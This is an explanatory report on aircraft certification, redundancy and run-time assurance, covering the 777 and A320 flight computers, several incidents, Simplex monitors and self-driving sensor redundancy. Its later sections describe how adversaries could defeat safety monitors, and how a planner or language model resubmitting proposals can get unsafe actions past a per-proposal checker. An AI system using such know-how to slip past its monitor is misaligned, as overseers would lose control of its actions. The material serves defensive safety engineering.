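The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. That figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic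 failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

Manufacturers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of components. The FAA accepts this calculation as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough.

Under the single-failure test, designers must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA defines a single failure broadly, as any set of failures "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". If contaminated fuel stops two pumps, that counts as one failure. The applicant must prove that failures are independent.

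If a catastrophe requires two failures and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must show that further protection is impractical and keep the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 or less. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the other failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours if the pair is to meet the 10⁻⁹ target.

### Searching for shared causes

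Because these calculations use the product rule, applicants also have to look for shared causes. They use methods from ARP4761, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. The current edition, ARP4761A, appeared in 2023. The FAA recognises the methods and divides the search into three studies.

In a *zonal safety analysis*, analysts examine the aircraft one physical area at a time. Two systems that share nothing on a wiring diagram may still run through the same compartment, where a leak from one can damage the other. Analysts also consider how an installer might route a cable or what a mechanic might knock loose. On the delivery drone, a zonal analysis might show that the monitor's new battery is next to the planner's, so a fire in one would destroy both.

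In a *particular risk analysis*, engineers take one outside event at a time, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire, and trace everything it could damage. The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 shows why they do this. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, but their pipes ran close together in the tail. When the tail engine's fan disc broke apart, the damage drained all three. The pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than 100 people died in the crash-landing. The FAA now covers burst engine rotors under separate rules and exempts them from the two tests above.

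In *common mode analysis*, engineers take each combination of failures that the calculation treats as independent and check whether one mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance could cause them all. An A320 on a test flight near Perpignan in 2008 had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. Workers had rinsed the aircraft days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them, froze during the flight and held them at nearly the same angle. Because the two wrong readings agreed, the automatic protection that the crew was trying to test did not activate. All seven people on board died.

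Analysts can rule out only the causes they think of, so designers also use diversity, which can protect against some causes nobody has identified. Boeing and Airbus have put that diversity in different places.

### Nine lanes in the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers that calculate how far its control surfaces should move. Each computer contains three *lanes*, complete processing units with their own power supplies, so nine processors perform the same calculation. Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing engineer, called the design "triple-triple redundant" in 1996.

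The three lanes in each computer use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, respectively. Each lane also has a different compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. A flaw in one processor or compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer.

However, all nine lanes run the same source code. Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write three versions. By its engineers' account, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that answering them would have destroyed the teams' independence, so Boeing concentrated its effort on one version. This was the "one good version" option in the comparison Hatton later made.

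The 777 resolves disagreements in two stages:

1. Within each computer, one lane is in command and the other two compare its results with their own. If they disagree with it, they can block its output so that another lane takes over.
2. The commanding lane also receives the commands that the other two computers propose, and sends out the middle value of the three. If the proposals for the elevator (the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose) are 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the output is 2.1.

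The second stage stops an extreme value from reaching the elevator even before the lanes have identified the faulty processor. Each computer can receive data from three buses but transmit on only one, so a computer that floods its bus with nonsense cannot stop the others from transmitting.

If all three computers fail, the electronic units that drive the actuators can take the pilots' inputs directly. This *direct mode* bypasses the flight computers and their software. Pilots can also select it with a switch, which they would need to do if all nine lanes produced the same wrong answer. As a last resort, pilots have limited control through cables to the stabiliser and one pair of spoilers.

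### Command and monitoring pairs in the Airbus A320

The A320, in service since 1988, has two types of computer for controlling pitch and roll. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) provide most of this control, and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) can take over part of it. Different companies built the two types, originally with Motorola processors in the ELACs and Intel processors in the SECs.

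Each computer has a command unit, which calculates an order and sends it to the actuators, and a monitoring unit, which repeats the calculation with different software. The two types of computer therefore use four software packages, one for each unit of each type.

If the two halves differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself. The time limit prevents brief, harmless differences from disconnecting healthy computers, but a wrong order can reach the elevator until the limit expires. The computer cannot tell from two results which half is wrong, but this does not matter if another computer is ready. ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators. If it fails, ELAC 1 takes over, and if both fail, a SEC does. Mechanical links to the rudder and the stabiliser let the pilots keep some control if all the computers fail.

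The two designs have different weak points:

| Shared fault | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one type of processor | One lane in each computer may fail, leaving two. | Both halves of an ELAC or a SEC may be wrong, but the other type of computer does not have the flaw. |
| Mistake in one program | All nine lanes may make it. Direct mode remains. | The other half should notice a difference, and another computer takes over. |
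| Mistake in the manufacturer's requirements | All nine lanes may make it. Direct mode remains. | All four programs may contain it. |
| False sensor data that passes the checks | Every computer may use it. | Every computer may use it. |

The A320's four software packages protect it better than the 777 against a programming mistake, but less than if they failed independently, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. The 777's middle-value rule hides one computer's error immediately, while an A320 has to detect the error and switch to another computer.

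Neither arrangement corrects false data. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that an accelerometer in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion had failed years earlier, and the unit had stopped using it. When a second accelerometer failed, a software error let the unit use the first one's false readings again. All the flight computers then received the same wrong acceleration. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned safely.

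### Qantas 72: false data that passed the checks

Three years later, false data reached the flight computers of an Airbus A330, which has the same arrangement of command and monitoring units as the A320. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

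The A330 has three units that supply air data and measure its motion. One began to send short bursts of wrong values, or spikes. The ATSB found that the unit was attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another, so that altitude data, for example, could arrive labelled as angle of attack. The flight computers had a procedure for rejecting such errors:

1. They compared the angles of attack from the three units and normally used the average of the first two.
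2. If either of those two strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the deviation lasted longer than one second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. If it ended sooner, they went back to the current values when the 1.2 seconds were over.

The procedure handled a single spike and a permanent fault correctly. However, a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended went straight into the average. The computers then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose to prevent one.

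The aircraft had enough redundancy, since two correct units were available throughout, but its redundant computers all followed the same flawed rule for combining the three values. Airbus later changed the rule. The ATSB never found out what triggered the fault in the data unit. It knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation, so a test programme of realistic length would almost certainly have missed the fault.

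### The 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

The original Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic weakness. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. The computers swapped roles between flights, so MCAS alternated between the two sensors.

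The left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high on 29 October 2018. The false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019 and led to 157 deaths.

The MCAS design could pass a rule against single failures because that rule applies only to catastrophic failure conditions. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades lower, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Under the current rule, a single failure may still cause a major failure condition, as long as the condition is remote, at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. The mistake was therefore in judging the consequences, before any analysis of shared causes would have begun.

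The US Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. Following that law, the FAA emphasises that applicants should clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. If the safety case relies on the crew, the applicant should check that the crew will notice the problem and can act in time, and should consider what happens if they respond late.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes:

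- The software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, unless both sensors show a new event.
- MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column.
- The two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands.

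Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Comparing them would not help if both gave the same wrong angle, as the frozen sensors did near Perpignan, but the limits on MCAS's movements would still apply.

### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of 2025

Airbus's system of backup computers had a widely publicised failure on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose in smooth air for four or five seconds. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement, but the aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline traced the event to ELAC 2, which it replaced. According to an early notice from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement "likely" happened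 during a switch from one ELAC to another.

Airbus concluded that one hardware model, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Solar radiation can change stored bits, and Airbus said publicly that it could corrupt data essential to the flight controls. In its notice to airlines, the company warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

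On 28 November 2025 EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, so fewer than 100 were still waiting by 1 December, according to Airbus.

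Using different types of computer gave only partial protection. The order covered only ELACs, and an A320 still had three SECs with different hardware and software. But a SEC can take over only after an ELAC has dropped out, and a sudden elevator movement could cause harm before then. Both ELACs also had the same vulnerability, as did those on thousands of other aircraft. A strong flare could have exposed many of them to radiation on the same day, so even failures on different aircraft would not have been independent.

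These findings are provisional because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation, has not yet published a probable cause. The link to solar radiation is Airbus's conclusion, which EASA adopted in its order. According to AeroInside, the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four cabin crew, up from ten injuries in the board's first notice.

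### Air India 2379: three hydraulic systems in four seconds

Diverse computers cannot move an A320's elevators or ailerons without hydraulic pressure. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, called green, blue and yellow, to make a complete loss of pressure extremely unlikely. On 4 August 2026 an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi registered the loss of all three.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) has issued a preliminary report. The account in the Financial Express' *Air India Phuket flight suffered triple hydraulic failure* gives this sequence:

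| Time after the first loss | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flight control system detects the loss of green pressure at 36,000 feet. |
| 4 seconds | It detects the loss of blue and yellow. |
| 5 seconds | The autopilot disconnects. |
| 8 seconds | A stall warning sounds. |
| Shortly afterwards | Blue recovers, followed by yellow and green, and the controls work normally again. |

The aircraft rose 372 feet and then fell to 292 feet below its assigned altitude. Airport medical teams treated 24 people, four of them for serious injuries (Business Today, *Air India Phuket Delhi flight lost all three hydraulic systems*). In a separate preliminary analysis, Airbus found that the elevators and ailerons were unavailable for about four seconds and moved without matching commands from the pilots (Raj, 2026, *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge*). The co-pilot pushed his sidestick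 forward after the stall warning, but the nose did not respond at first.

Something almost certainly connected the losses of the three systems, but investigators have not established what it was. If each system failed independently, on average once every 10,000 flight hours, the chance that the other two would both fail within four seconds of the first would be about one in 80 trillion.

One possible cause is the power transfer unit, which lets the green and yellow systems pressurise each other without exchanging fluid. Since 28 July the airline had been operating the aircraft with a fault involving that unit, under a provision that permits flights with certain faults. But the unit does not serve the blue system, so it could not explain the whole event by itself. Investigators have also taken hydraulic components and fluid samples, which could reveal contamination or a maintenance error common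 to all three systems.

The indication of lost pressure may instead have been false. Raj reports that Airbus asked Air India to inspect the pressure sensors, switches and wiring as well as the hydraulics. If the pressure was really lost, the shared cause lies in the hydraulic systems or something that affected them all, but if it was normal, the flight computers may have responded to false signals. The two problems would need different repairs, and adding a fourth hydraulic system would not necessarily fix the second.

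The Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* (2026) points out that the AAIB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the three systems failed together or how they recovered within seconds, so it is too early to say which part of the common-cause analysis, if any, missed something. Some newer Airbus models, such as the A380 and A350, have only two hydraulic systems but add actuators with their own electric power. These would keep working after a hydraulic failure, but they might still stop if a computer wrongly switched them off.

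### What the methods assume about malice

All of these analyses treat failures as accidents. They consider outside events such as icing, lightning, bird strikes and faulty navigation services, but the FAA's definition of these events "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore applies only to an aircraft that is not under attack.

An attacker could turn some of the rare events above into reliable ones. The second spike on Qantas 72 had to arrive at a particular moment. Someone who knew about the 1.2-second rule and could send false data to the flight computers could have timed the spike correctly on every attempt. A person who altered the 777's source code before the compilers processed it could affect all nine lanes, however different their processors are.

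Aviation has separate standards for deliberate interference, published by RTCA, which also publishes DO-178C. DO-326A (2014) sets out the security process for aircraft design and certification, DO-356A (2018) supplies the methods, and DO-355A (2020) covers aircraft in service. EASA has required protection against such interference for new large aircraft since 2021. The FAA proposed a similar rule in August 2024, after years of imposing special conditions on individual aircraft types.

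The security process starts from the harms that the safety assessment has already identified, and then departs from it:

1. Analysts ask whether unauthorised electronic access could cause each harm. They trace possible routes, such as wireless links, maintenance laptops and the ports through which mechanics load software.
2. They judge how difficult each attack would be, given the protections in its way, instead of calculating a failure rate.
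3. They require stronger protection, and better evidence for it, where the harm would be more severe.
4. Testers try to defeat the protections, an activity that DO-356A calls *refutation*.
5. After delivery, the airline has to protect software updates, access credentials and maintenance equipment, and report security problems.

Refutation resembles the adaptive attacks on image classifiers and has the same limit: a failure to break in does not prove that nobody could.

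The security standards cover unauthorised electronic interaction, including malicious software, but exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. If the drone's operator used both the safety and the security methods from airliners, the safety methods would cover a receiver that failed by chance, and the security methods would cover a stolen maintenance login. The operator would still need a separate plan for an attacker with a jammer.

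## How can a simple monitor contain a controller too complex to verify?

The certification methods for airliners work best on software whose behaviour engineers can specify and check. Engineers cannot do this for the drone's learned planner, because a trained neural network generates its routes. With run-time assurance, the planner can remain unverified, because the monitor lets it fly the drone only while the fallback could still take over safely.

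### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sha, summarised it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha uses sorting as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but not a fast and complicated one. The fast program runs first. It may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and it has to finish within a time limit. A short verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or its result fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct however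 bad the fast program is.

A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is correct. Simplex uses an easier test, which is whether the fallback could still keep the drone safe after the command:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as flying north at 15 metres a second.
2. The monitor calculates the position and speed the drone would have by the next check.
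3. If the fallback could keep the drone inside the permitted area from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.
5. In a *latched* design, the fallback keeps control until the drone meets a set condition, such as a complete stop. In an *unlatched* design, the planner regains control as soon as the drone is back in a safe state.

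The third step depends on a distinction that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes between two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set from which the fallback can prevent any later violation. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

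A safe set S is *forward invariant*, meaning that if the system is in S when the fallback takes over, it stays in S from then on. The set depends on the fallback, so better brakes make it larger. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe a version in which engineers design the fallback to make S as large as possible, while the other controller can have any design that keeps the system in S.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Besides its new, sophisticated control software, the aircraft has a secondary controller based on rules from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. In Sha's view, the newer software should keep the aircraft within the range the older rules can handle.

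The architecture works only if the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, both run on time, and the fallback works despite every fault the designers assumed. The first version of the delivery drone failed the first condition because one malformed message could stop both the planner and the monitor.

### Why the monitor must act before the boundary

Suppose the drone's fallback is to brake to a hover. If the drone flies straight at the boundary at speed v, the fallback takes t seconds to start braking, and the brakes slow the drone by a metres per second every second, then

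stopping distance = v × t + v² ⁄ (2a).

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |

If the monitor waited to brake until the drone reached the boundary at 15 metres a second, the drone would stop 30 metres outside. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres a second more than triples the stopping distance, so a fixed margin is either unsafe for a fast drone or larger than a slow one needs.

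Even 30 metres is too little if the planner can accelerate the drone during the delay. At 3 metres per second squared, the drone would reach 16.5 metres per second before braking and need about 35 metres to stop. An error of up to 3 metres in the measured position raises the margin to 38 metres. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the planner could give, because nobody has verified that the planner will not give it.

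The choice of fallback also changes the margin. At 15 metres a second and a height of 60 metres, cutting the motors requires the 52-metre margin calculated earlier, while braking requires 30 metres. But braking depends on working motors and a flight controller, so engineers would have to verify that controller too.

Designers can calculate the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is often the only practical choice for complicated systems, and that it adapts more easily when conditions change. But small errors in the starting state can grow over a long simulated manoeuvre. The simulation must also end in a state that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as hovering or resting on the ground for a drone, or flying in a circle for an aeroplane.

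### Use in aircraft

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for these designs, in 2017. It originally covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. Designs that follow the practice surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The practice gives developers and regulators a common structure for a safety argument, but each developer still has to show that the monitor and recovery functions work.

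The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter applies the same method to a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

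The system is a monitor that simulates its own fallback. It finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates the path of an automatic recovery and carries out the recovery when that path would hit the terrain.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could be dangerous or lead them to switch the system off. The system therefore waits until the last instant to intervene.

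Development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The total may have risen since that page was written, because the system was still in service on F-16s in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

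AFRL, which helped develop the system, also claims that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Checking this percentage requires a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent, as well as the number of saves.

Auto GCAS is a software update to the F-16's digital flight computers, so it is not physically separate from the aircraft's other systems. An unconscious pilot cannot corrupt those computers, but a faulty learned planner running on them might.

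NASA's Safeguard geofence has the separation that Auto GCAS lacks. It treats the whole autopilot as the unverified controller, and its fallback, cutting the motors, works even if the autopilot has crashed. The operator can also change the autopilot without verifying the geofence again, as long as the new autopilot does not make the drone faster or heavier than the geofence was designed for. Cutting the motors makes the drone fall to the ground, so nobody should be underneath.

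### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

A geofence needs only a position, a speed and a map. A self-driving car also has to avoid objects that are on no map, and the software that detects them is usually a neural network. Perception Simplex, which researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere published in 2024, adds a second detector that uses ordinary geometry instead of learning. This detector groups laser measurements from a lidar sensor into objects. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

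y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the detector will find any obstacle half a metre high within 40 metres. A car with the same delay and braking as the drone could then drive at up to about 64 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the geometric detector finds, the monitor stops the car.

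The geometric detector cannot identify an object or its lane, so the car may stop for something harmless beside the road. Synergistic Simplex, released in May 2026, reduces these stops by letting information pass both ways between the monitor and the planner. When the monitor rejects a plan, it can send the planner the obstacles' locations and request a new plan. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the monitor accepts the new plan only if it passes the same verified check, and otherwise brakes.

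Sending information from the neural network to the monitor is riskier, and safety standards normally prohibit it. Bansal and colleagues divide the network's functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector:

- *Upstream* functions supply the obstacle detector with data, as an image-cleaning step might. The monitor must not use them, because one fault could then mislead both detectors.
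- *Downstream* functions use the obstacle detector's output, as a route planner does. The researchers exclude them because they would create a loop that the proof does not cover.
- *Independent* functions neither supply the obstacle detector nor use its output. The monitor may use these, and the researchers chose lane detection.

With lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores those further to the side. Bansal and colleagues prove that a missed obstacle still cannot cause a collision if the lane detector is correct. The proof also assumes that the sensors work, the obstacles do not move towards the car, and the car stays below its maximum safe speed.

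If the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are both wrong, the new design is less safe than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error by itself leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error makes the monitor fail too. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5:

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both are wrong | Example |
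|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But the added risk is small only if f₃ is small or both detectors are rarely wrong together. Their definition of independence does not ensure the second condition, because it allows both detectors to use the same camera. Glare could make the network misplace the lane and miss the obstacle at the same moment.

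The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. With a harmless obstacle near the lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished only one of ten routes and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. The network alone finished all ten and was about a third faster.

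In a separate simulator, sending obstacle locations to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. The improvement from one route in ten to seven in ten is large, but it comes from a single type of scene with correct lane detection, so the tests did not measure the effect of a wrong lane estimate. No experiment combined both directions of communication in one system.

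### Which assumptions could an adversary break?

Simplex protects well against an attack on the learned controller alone. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list adversarial attacks among the threats that make neural networks untrustworthy. An altered image that fools the planner can only produce another bad command, and the proof already covers every command the planner could give. An attacker therefore has more to gain from the assumptions behind the monitor and fallback:

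| Assumption | A possible attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's measurements are true. | Hide an obstacle from the lidar, or send a false position signal. | The monitor approves a dangerous command. |
| The lane estimate is correct. | Paint false lane markings. | Synergistic Simplex may not brake for an obstacle in the car's lane. |
| Obstacles do not move towards the vehicle. | Push a cart into the road just in front of the car. | Braking starts too late. |
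| The vehicle brakes as the model predicts. | Pour oil on the road, or hang a weight from the drone. | The vehicle needs more room to stop. |
| Nobody has altered the monitor or fallback. | Install malicious software on the computer they run on. | The monitor may never intervene. |

The lane attack is possible only because Synergistic Simplex uses the network's lane estimate. The attack would also work only if the network missed the obstacle, but an attacker could choose one that it often misses.

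Wider margins can protect against some of these attacks. If the drone's designers assume a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the stopping distance at 15 metres a second grows from 30 metres to 45, and the drone can still stop in time with some unexpected weight on board. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that guarantee safety for every model within stated limits, but an attacker may be able to exceed those limits.

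Other researchers have tried to protect the monitor itself. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex to defend against malicious attacks after Stuxnet had shown that industrial controllers were vulnerable. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone with two separate software environments on one multi-core processor. The secure environment runs only the programs needed for basic control. If a cyber-attack stops the normal flight controller, the drone can still fly home. However, the two environments share a chip, so a flaw in the software that separates them could give an attacker access to both.

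### Why repeated proposals can defeat a monitor

Run-time assurance is meant to let developers retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical preprint from September, shows that this fails for a common way of checking commands. The paper uses "generator" for any source of proposed actions, such as a learned controller, a language model or a search program.

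In the criticised pattern, the monitor tests each proposal separately and has a known probability α of wrongly approving an unsafe one. For example, it might run a limited number of random simulations of each route. If the generator keeps submitting new proposals until one passes, the risk grows as it does with an attacker who guesses repeatedly. With α at 5% and independent errors, the probability of approving an unsafe action is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty. This can happen without a hostile generator, because many planners try another option when a check rejects the first. A new planner that makes more attempts can therefore raise the risk even if the monitor stays the same, so the safety case still depends on the planner.

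Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor calculate the complete set of permitted actions and limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. They prove that this probability equals the highest chance of an unsafe action that any generator can achieve in one decision, even if it can see the monitor's errors and choose among them. The generator must have no other route to the motors. The monitor must also not skip a check just because the generator reports high confidence, since a hostile generator could always report that.

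Over a whole flight, the probability of breaking the safety rule is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the drone's true state ever falls outside the range the monitor allows for, εₜ is the probability of an error in calculating the permitted set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the proof of the fallback. If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every εₜ is zero. For example, the drone's monitor could treat every position within 3 metres of the measured one as possible, and permit only speeds at which the drone could stop in time from all of those positions. If the measurement is accurate to within 3 metres, no number of proposals will get an unsafe speed approved. Repeated proposals also do not make a bad measurement worse.

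The preprint also proves a limit on what a monitor can do with ambiguous evidence. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α now be the probability of permitting it when it is dangerous, β the probability of refusing it when it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the evidence separates the situations. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If a false signal makes the drone's readings identical inside and outside the boundary, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the drone continue in at most 1% of dangerous cases must then forbid it from continuing in at least 99% of safe ones. No rule for interpreting the readings can avoid this, although the monitor could still permit an action that is safe in both situations.

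The results do not show how to calculate the safe actions or prove that the fallback works, and they cover only one monitor on one path to the motors. An estimate of Γ from ordinary flights would not hold under attack.

### Hazards outside the monitor's model

The main criticism of run-time assurance is that it guarantees safety only against the hazards its designers built the monitor to check for. A perfect geofence will not prevent the drone from hitting a crane inside the permitted area or dropping a parcel on someone. The model can also leave out a particular hazard, even when it covers hazards of that kind. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the example of a pedestrian missing from the system's description of the scene. Software that reasons from that description may be formally correct and still choose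 a dangerous action.

Designers can add monitors for more hazards, but many are hard to recognise with simple software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, acknowledge that a monitor for an AI perception system may itself need AI. Such a monitor would be too complex to verify in the way Simplex requires, and it might miss the same objects as the system it checks.

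Defenders of the method reply that a limited guarantee is still worth having. Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add confidence in a system, not to justify accepting a controller that nobody trusts at all. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software report when it is uncertain or outside the conditions it was built for, so that the monitor can limit the planner or switch to the fallback. This would help with a blurred image, but not with a pedestrian the software misses with high confidence.

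Bloomfield and Rushby argue that checking AI from outside is difficult but more feasible than making the AI itself trustworthy. They want any AI-based checker to differ from the system it monitors and to be "demonstrably more reliable". Their reply is convincing for hazards that a monitor can measure directly, such as the drone's distance from a boundary or an F-16's height above the ground. For a hazard that only another neural network can recognise, developers could no longer rely on a proof and would have to measure how often the checker and the planner fail on the same cases.

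## Do separate sensors and software protect self-driving vehicles from attack?

Makers of self-driving cars use several types of sensor so that their neural networks are less likely to miss the same objects. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. How much this helps against an attacker depends on how the car uses the readings.

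### Three ways to combine sensors

In *sensor fusion*, software combines readings from different sensors into one model of the car's surroundings. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that most advanced systems then in production worked this way, including those of Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu. The sensors compensate for each other's weaknesses, since a camera image contains no direct measure of depth and lidar captures little texture. But the car reacts only to objects that remain after the readings are combined.

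Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds two complete perception systems. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each produces its own model of everything around the car, and the company ran a separate fleet of test cars for each.

The two systems still share a crowdsourced map and a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, both of which Mobileye lists among the foundations of its design. The rules calculate safe distances from assumptions such as how hard the car in front might brake. If that assumption is wrong, both systems can approve a gap that is too short. The car also needs a way to choose when its subsystems disagree. For cases that a majority vote cannot settle, Mobileye uses a primary system that proposes a path,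 a guardian that checks it and a fallback that replaces it if the check fails.

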